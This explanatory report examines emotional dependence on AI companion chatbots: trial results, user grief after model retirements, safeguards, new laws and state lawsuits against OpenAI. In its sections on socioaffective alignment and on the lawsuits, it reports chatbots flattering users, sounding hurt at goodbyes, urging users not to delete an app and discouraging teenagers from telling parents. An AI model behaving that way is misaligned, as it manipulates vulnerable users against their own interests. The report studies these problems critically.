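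The comparison between groups is more informative. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who used a relationship-seeking version than among those who used a relationship-avoiding one, or one extra person in every 23. The difference was about 9 points, or one in 11, between people who discussed their own lives with a relationship-seeking version and people who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

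### No gain in well-being

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on either score. The estimated effects were 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations, precise enough that a benefit of more than about 0.1 is unlikely.

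People felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking model than to a relationship-avoiding one, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage also shrank over the month.

The topic mattered a little more. People who talked about their own lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy (0.06 standard deviations). But they were no worse off than the single-session group, while the policy group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed opportunity more than direct harm, since people might have got more out of spending the time another way. The French trial of daily personal conversations did find harm, and it is better evidence on this point because it had a randomly assigned control group.

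### How much four weeks can tell us

Most of these effects are modest. If a typical user of a relationship-avoiding version rated their sadness at 44 out of 100, a typical user of a relationship-seeking one would rate it at 50. Both versions are altered models, so someone who switched from an ordinary chatbot to a relationship-seeking one would probably change less.

Participants had twenty conversations of five to ten minutes with the model, or between about one and a half and three and a half hours in total. A devoted user of a companion app could exceed that in a weekend. The researchers also chose the model, and participants had not picked a name or history for it. Even so little contact could change whether people thought AI was conscious.

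We can't simply multiply the trial's effects to estimate what years of use would do. Attachment might keep growing, level off or fade as the novelty wears off. People's view of the model as a friend or a tool had settled by the end of the first week, which suggests some effects level off early. Memory had little effect on attachment in the trial, though participants easily noticed whether the model remembered them. It might matter more over years, since the model had little to remember after only a few weeks.

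Longer studies usually can't use random assignment. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes a study based on social media posts and users' own accounts. One of the researchers, Talayeh Aledavood, warned that "we don’t yet know what these systems are doing to us".

The trial also used text, so it cannot show whether a relationship-seeking voice would have a stronger effect. A voice can sound pleased to hear from someone, which might increase attachment or make an already friendly model off-putting. People can become fond of a particular voice. When OpenAI announced that it would retire some of ChatGPT's voice modes, users were furious, according to TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’*. But people have protested just as loudly over text models.

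### The trend across 100 models

Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Each model answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points per year of release.

The typical model from 2025 behaved like Llama at a strength of 0.27, about halfway between unaltered Llama and the strength that produced the most attachment. A further rise of the same kind could make users more likely to become attached to chatbots.

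The trend across models is clear, but it doesn't measure what users experience. A model that hardly anyone uses counts as much as one with hundreds of millions of users. Each model wrote only one reply to each prompt, while relationships develop over many exchanges. Some prompts were messages from people seeking emotional support, and a model could score higher by responding more warmly to those without becoming friendlier on practical tasks such as spreadsheets. The data end in 2025, and companies have since released several generations of models.

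### When a companion changes overnight

When a company changes or retires a chatbot, its users lose the version they knew. Because this happens on a known date and is outside the users' control, researchers can treat it as a natural experiment and compare behaviour before and after.

In February 2023, Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic role-play from the app after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. The change also affected adult subscribers in other countries, some of whom felt their partner had rejected them. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it had designed to be less sycophantic. Many users praised the new model as more professional, but others described profound grief, according to Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*.

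De Freitas, who also led the experiments on companions and loneliness, studied both changes with colleagues at Harvard. They classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after each change. Boles (2026) reports the main figures in *Chatbot attachment issues*.

| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change (%) | 13 | 20 |
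| Negative posts after the change (%) | 38 | 33 |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health (%) | about 20 | about 15 |

Users of both Replika and ChatGPT wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Negative posts increased about twice as much for Replika, which fits its focus on intimate relationships. But Replika's change also came without warning and removed a whole feature, whereas OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance.

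These are percentages of posts, so a small group of users can raise them by posting more. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts in an ordinary month, 130 of them negative. If a few dozen angry users add 400 complaints to the usual posts, the negative share rises from 13 to 38 per cent, even though most members feel no different. Users may also complain without grieving, as they do when an email program is redesigned. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, some users called it painful, but they also argued that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

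The posts about mental health are more worrying because they contained words such as "depressed", "suicide" and "can't cope". The posts are not diagnoses, and they made up at most a fifth of the posts about loss. De Freitas told Boles that people who post on these forums probably react more strongly than the average user and may have fewer friends offline.

### Protests and private grief

OpenAI soon gave paying users access to GPT-4o again, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Eight months later, a campaign called Keep4o was still trying to save it, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that people could run it themselves. The campaign shows that some people had a strong and lasting preference for one model, but nobody has published a count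 of how many grieved for it.

The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study of the GPT-4o protests. People who felt that OpenAI had forced the model change on them were more likely to demand rights and fair treatment, but not more likely to express an emotional bond, so some of the anger was about having no say. Others wouldn't consider taking their companion to a competitor because they believed it could not exist there, as one wrote: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

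That remark suggests attachment in the psychological sense, because the user would not accept a substitute. According to Harvard D3, a research institute, De Freitas argues that companion users show all the main signs of attachment, including distress at separation. Some of his evidence is slight, such as a study of 14 Replika users.

In July 2026, at least two large platforms removed the companions that users in China had built, on the day new rules for humanlike AI took effect. Users had to decide whether to rebuild their companions elsewhere. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer", 2026) describes Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong. One evening her companion, Ai Rui, asked for her beef stew. She told him to wait until she got home, and the app notified her that he no longer existed. Some users copied out years of messages, sometimes more than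 a million characters, to rebuild their companions in other programs. Cheng Yu decided against it. The article reports that users like her thought a companion would not be the same after the move.

A study of online posts would miss Cheng Yu, who glanced at other users' discussions but did not join the protests and had told nobody about the relationship. Forum studies also miss people who moved on easily, people who were relieved to be free of a habit, and people who don't write in the language the researchers chose. We can therefore tell from these studies that some users grieved, but not whether the studies overstate or understate the total amount of grief.

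Interviews can reach quieter users, but they also have gaps. For *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 people in China who had an emotional relationship with a chatbot. All the participants were between 18 and 35, and 45 were women. Thirty-three described distress at losing access or at the chatbot losing its memory, and 25 described the loss of shared history as something like grief. The interviewers also asked how people would feel if the chatbot forgot them, so some answers may describe an imagined loss.

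People's beliefs about their companion also affect how they take its loss. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied online communities of companion users and found that reactions to losing a companion depended on how human it seemed, whom users held responsible and whether they thought the loss was final. A user who expects a company to reverse an update may campaign for the reversal, while one who believes the companion has died may mourn.

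### What people write to their companions

Conversations can show signs of dependence that people might not report in a survey. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after excluding those that were only role-play. Coders looked for 14 behaviours that might indicate what the researchers call emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that is becoming compulsive, exclusive or a threat to the user's independence. They looked separately for 35 kinds of harm, such as distress that the chatbot caused or made worse.

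At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2 per cent of the histories, and harm appeared in 10.5 per cent. The first figure includes less serious behaviours, such as confiding in the chatbot and treating it as a real companion. One user was counted for asking a chatbot about its life as a spy. More serious signs were rare. Five histories included a claim that only the AI could meet the user's needs, and one showed the user returning compulsively. A few people also accounted for most of the flagged messages, with five histories containing 61 per cent of them.

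The messages, which the researchers lightly paraphrased to protect users' privacy, give a sense of what dependence can look like. One woman told her AI partner, "Sometimes I feel like you don't care if I come around anymore." She felt guilty about not making enough time for it and complained that it no longer sent her gifts, flowers and poems. She seems to have been enjoying the relationship less while still wanting it, much like the pattern Kirk and colleagues looked for.

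Another user asked a chatbot for advice about her boyfriend and warned it, "If we break up and everything goes badly, I'll hold you responsible." She was also sad to be confiding in an AI because she felt she had nobody else. The coders counted such sadness as a harm, although the chatbot may only have made her notice loneliness she already felt. A man who had just learned that his wife was unfaithful turned to Replika, and when it asked his name, he told it to pretend to be human for once.

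Nguyen and colleagues stress that the behaviours often occurred without visible harm, and that even when the two appeared together, one may not have caused the other. People who donate their conversations may also differ from those who keep them private. The histories provide little evidence about how attachment grows, because only 63 participants' records had usable dates, and half of those covered about two and a half hours or less.

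## Product design and law meant to limit dependence

Companies usually judge a chatbot by whether people like its replies and come back. Someone becoming dependent on it may do both, so the chatbot can look successful while harming that person.

### Short-term approval and later harm

People comparing two replies choose within minutes, so their choice can't reflect how months of such replies will affect them. In the relationship-seeking trial, for example, the friendlier versions lost most of their early lead within a month. People also give higher ratings to sycophantic replies.

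Companies can also have a financial incentive to encourage dependence. A companion app that sells subscriptions earns more the longer people stay attached to their companion. The incentive is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot with a flat monthly fee, because each extra message adds to the company's computing costs, but the company still loses income when a subscriber leaves.

For years companies also knew little about the harm. According to The New York Times, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before its joint research with MIT. One of the researchers called the work "going into the darkness trying to see what you find".

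### Socioaffective alignment

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act on people's goals, and have often treated those goals as fixed. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that a long relationship with a chatbot can change those goals. Suppose a shy man starts using a chatbot in January to rehearse conversations with his colleagues, and by April would rather talk to the chatbot than to them. The chatbot is giving him what he wants, but it helped create that want, which might have dismayed him in January. Socioaffective alignment means judging the chatbot by its effect on him over the whole period, including how it changes what he wants.

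Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues call the main danger "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more to clean up. A chatbot trained to make conversations longer could similarly learn to flatter people or to sound hurt when they say goodbye, even if nobody at the company intended it. The paper cites a report that Replika chatbots had tried to talk users out of deleting the app.

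They set out three questions for designers. Should a chatbot give people what they want now or what will serve them later? How can people's choices remain their own when the chatbot keeps influencing what they prefer? And how should designers weigh the comfort of an AI companion against the need for other people? One suggestion is deliberate friction, such as making a student attempt a problem before the chatbot helps. Another is software that shows users patterns in their behaviour they might not approve of.

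The proposal is clearer about its goal than about how to measure it. The shy man may sincerely report in April that he is happier, and a company that overrules him could be wrong about what is good for him. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to tell a legitimate change of preference from undue influence. In practice, though, the proposal means that companies need to test chatbots on the same people over weeks, as Kirk later did in the relationship-seeking trial.

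### Reminders

Someone who comes to harm through dependence usually gets there in steps, and each of the common safeguards targets a different one.

| Measure | What it does | Step it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Age check | Gives minors a restricted version or keeps them out | Starting to use the product |
| Break reminder | Suggests stopping after a long session | Talking for too long |
| Machine reminder | Tells users that they are talking to AI | Treating the chatbot as a person |
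| Less human-like wording | Removes claims of feelings, romance or a special bond | Becoming attached |
| Steering towards people | Encourages users to talk to friends, family or professionals | Withdrawing from others |
| Crisis referral | Offers a helpline or alerts a parent | Suicide or self-harm |

OpenAI announced break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions in 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) mentions them but gives no figures on whether people took the breaks or felt better afterward. The reminders may not reach the right people. The young adults who called themselves dependent differed from others more in how often they opened a chatbot than in how long they stayed, and someone who opens ChatGPT 15 times a day for five minutes may never see a reminder. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour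 a day. Giving up ChatGPT for two weeks made people slightly less lonely in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, but a two-week break is a far bigger change than a pause a user can dismiss with a tap.

Reminders that the chatbot is a machine have a different problem, which is that most users already know. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery affected people even when they knew the reply came from AI. A reminder might still help a young child, or an adult who has begun to believe that the chatbot is conscious. It could also hurt someone who is already sad about having only an AI to confide in. Voice users would need to hear the reminder, since they may not be looking at the screen.

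### Changing the replies

Of these measures, changing the chatbot's manner has the best evidence. In the relationship-seeking trial, people became less attached to the less friendly versions, and their well-being was no worse, so making a chatbot less friendly would probably do users little harm. But the trial doesn't show how much dependence a company would prevent by removing a few phrases from an ordinary chatbot.

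OpenAI has rules of this kind for minors. O'Leary (2026), the company's head of global policy, writes in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* that ChatGPT must not engage in romance with them, encourage them to depend on it emotionally, or present itself as human or sentient.

OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to steer people towards others. In its published example, a user says that they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them, says it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and ends by asking what makes talking to it feel easier, which invites the user to continue the chat. Clinicians can judge whether that is a good reply, but not whether the user then contacted a friend. In the experiments on choosing a listener, talking to a stranger made people more willing to choose a human next time, but a chatbot can only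 suggest such a conversation.

### Age checks and crisis referral

In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections and parental controls. OpenAI moves people into it if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18.

Age estimates misclassify some teenagers as adults and some adults as teenagers. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18 and the software classifies 90% of people correctly, whatever their age. It will put 90 teenagers in the restricted version and miss 10. It will also put 90 of the 900 adults there, so half the people in the restricted version will be adults. Better software would reduce both errors, but an age check only determines who gets the protections, so any benefit also depends on how well the protections work.

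The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) found that some of the safeguards don't work. The institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT still refused sexually explicit role-play, as promised. But when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, no alert arrived. O'Leary argues that memory of past conversations helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns, so it might do better with established accounts, though it shouldn't need a pattern to notice an explicit statement about suicide. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe.

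Crisis referral comes late and does nothing about dependence itself. It is also harder when someone has a long relationship with a chatbot, because the signs of risk may be spread over many conversations. OpenAI has tested "safety summaries" meant to help ChatGPT detect risks that only become clear over time. It reports that in everyday chats, people had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, which suggests that the safeguard doesn't make the product worse. So far the summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, not emotional dependence.

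### OpenAI's estimate and tests of emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03 per cent of messages, show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". Platformer put this at about 1.2 million people, based on ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI separately estimated that the same percentage of users have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and some people fall into both groups.

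OpenAI's figure is far below the 4 per cent of UK adults who use AI for emotional support every day, partly because OpenAI was looking for signs of something more serious, an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. The estimate can also miss people, because it counts users only if they write something that week that reveals their attachment.

OpenAI's published figure could also be too high. When a condition is rare, even accurate software produces many false alarms relative to real cases. If OpenAI's classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, those errors alone would make up 0.10 per cent of users, two-thirds of the published figure. OpenAI warns of this problem and says its estimates may change materially.

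The company also tested how ChatGPT replies to people who show these signs.

| Test of replies about emotional reliance | Result for the October 2025 model |
|---|---|
| Recent real conversations | About 80% fewer replies that broke OpenAI's guidelines than with the August version of GPT-5 |
| Difficult conversations graded by clinicians | 42% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o |
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations graded by software | 97% of replies met the guidelines, up from 50% for the earlier GPT-5 |

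These are large improvements by OpenAI's own definition of a good reply. That definition is open to dispute, since clinicians who graded replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. More importantly, all three tests grade the chatbot's replies, and none measures whether users became less dependent. A user could receive perfect replies every night for a year and still lose sleep talking to the chatbot.

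OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. This could reduce the influence of short-term ratings, since developers would also have to look at a reliance score before a release. However, the announcement did not set a score that would block a release.

### The law in December 2026

Several governments now regulate chatbots that people treat as companions. For China, the table describes the draft rules published in December 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, not the final text.

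| Law | Services covered | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if users could be misled; keep a protocol on suicide and self-harm; give known minors a break reminder every three hours | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
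| California, Adam's Law | The same chatbots, mainly where minors use them | Check ages; assess risks; limit time, memory and human-like behaviour; undergo audits | Up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one; harmed children can also sue |
| New York, companion law | AI companions, for users of any age | Keep a protocol on suicide and self-harm; tell users at the start and every three hours that they are not talking to a human | Up to $15,000 a day |
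| China, rules on human-like AI (draft) | Services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally | Watch for dependence and step in; suggest a break after two hours; bring in a person when a user threatens suicide | Warnings, orders to make corrections, suspension of the service |
| European Union, AI Act | AI systems that interact directly with people | Disclose that the system is AI unless this is obvious; avoid manipulation that causes significant harm | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for failing to disclose; up to €35 million or 7% for manipulation |

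The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines companion chatbots more broadly than most people would. Bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service are exempt, but a general-purpose chatbot that remembers its users and talks to them warmly probably counts as a companion. A smart speaker is exempt only if it doesn't sustain a relationship and is unlikely to provoke an emotional response, so a voice assistant could lose the exemption as it becomes more companionable. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

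According to CalMatters (2025), some child-safety groups that had supported SB 243 turned against it because they thought late changes conceded too much to the industry. They backed a stricter bill that would have kept chatbots from children unless companies could show that the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harm.

Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, revives parts of that bill. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law. Its text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies either to determine users' ages or to give everyone the protections meant for children. Unless a parent changes the settings, a minor can talk to a chatbot for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day, and notifications and most memory of past conversations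 are switched off. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, simulating romance, claiming to have emotions, flattering excessively or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.

The evidence is stronger for the rules on a chatbot's manner than for the time limits, because researchers have randomly varied manner and seen attachment change, while the link between long use and harm comes mostly from people who chose how long to use a chatbot. Switching off memory has less support, since memory made little difference to attachment in the relationship-seeking trial. All of this evidence comes from adults, and children may react differently.

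Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, including break reminders every three hours, but gives no date for the deletion. New California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, while most of the replacement duties begin on 1 July 2027. California may therefore require no break reminders for minors during the six months in between.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, relies mainly on the kind of reminder that most users don't need. China's draft rules went furthest towards treating dependence as a problem in itself. They barred companies from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and required them to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, which companies could do only by closely monitoring intimate conversations. The final rules took effect in July 2026. The EU's AI Act has no duty specific to emotional dependence,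 and it would be hard to prove that a chatbot's warmth amounts to harmful manipulation.

The United States has no comparable federal law. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors, but O'Leary still wrote of "the absence of federal action" when she endorsed the California bill at the end of August 2026.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They used general consumer protection laws, so the cases don't depend on special rules for chatbots. Florida had brought a similar case in June.

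The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They also allege that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT has encouraged teenagers to share personal information with it and has at times discouraged them from telling their parents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages.

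In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. The company also called for rules that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company".

Fortune notes that all the incidents in the lawsuits may date from before August, when ChatGPT for Teens came out. The states answer that the new version may be no safer. Research supports part of the states' account, since people trust agreeable chatbots more and are more eager to use them again. But it can't establish what OpenAI intended, or whether ChatGPT caused a particular person's delusion or death. The lawsuits could still change ChatGPT without a verdict. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram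 as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

### What restrictions could cost users

Restrictions on companion chatbots would take them away from some people they help. Fifteen minutes with one relieved loneliness about as well as a conversation with a stranger, and a teenager who is awake and miserable at 3 a.m. may have no one else to talk to. Adam's Law still lets chatbots give children information about abuse, bullying and neglect, but it also allows companies to exclude minors, which may be cheaper than risking a penalty for each affected child. Adults can lose access too. Cheng Yu, the restaurant owner in Shandong, lost her companion on the day China's rules took effect.

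O'Leary makes a related argument about learning, writing that in a given week, nearly nine in ten of the teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity. This is a company defending its product, and a teenager can do homework with a chatbot and also depend on it. Still, a ban would remove the homework help along with the risk.

Age checks also reduce privacy, and much of that loss falls on adults. An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager has to prove their age to get the full product back, perhaps by giving an identity document to a company that may already hold their most private conversations. California's approach reveals less, because the phone's operating system or app store passes on only an age bracket and the chatbot company needn't see a document. But it depends on the device having the right age for the user, which it may not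 when a child uses a parent's phone.

Alerts to parents raise a harder problem. A girl who is thinking about suicide because of what happens at home may stop confiding in a chatbot once she learns that it could notify her parents. Adam's Law partly addresses this by letting the company connect a child directly to a helpline instead of alerting a parent when a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent. The duty to alert also doesn't apply if it would put the child at risk of serious harm, but to use that exception the company has to judge from a conversation whether the child's home is safe.
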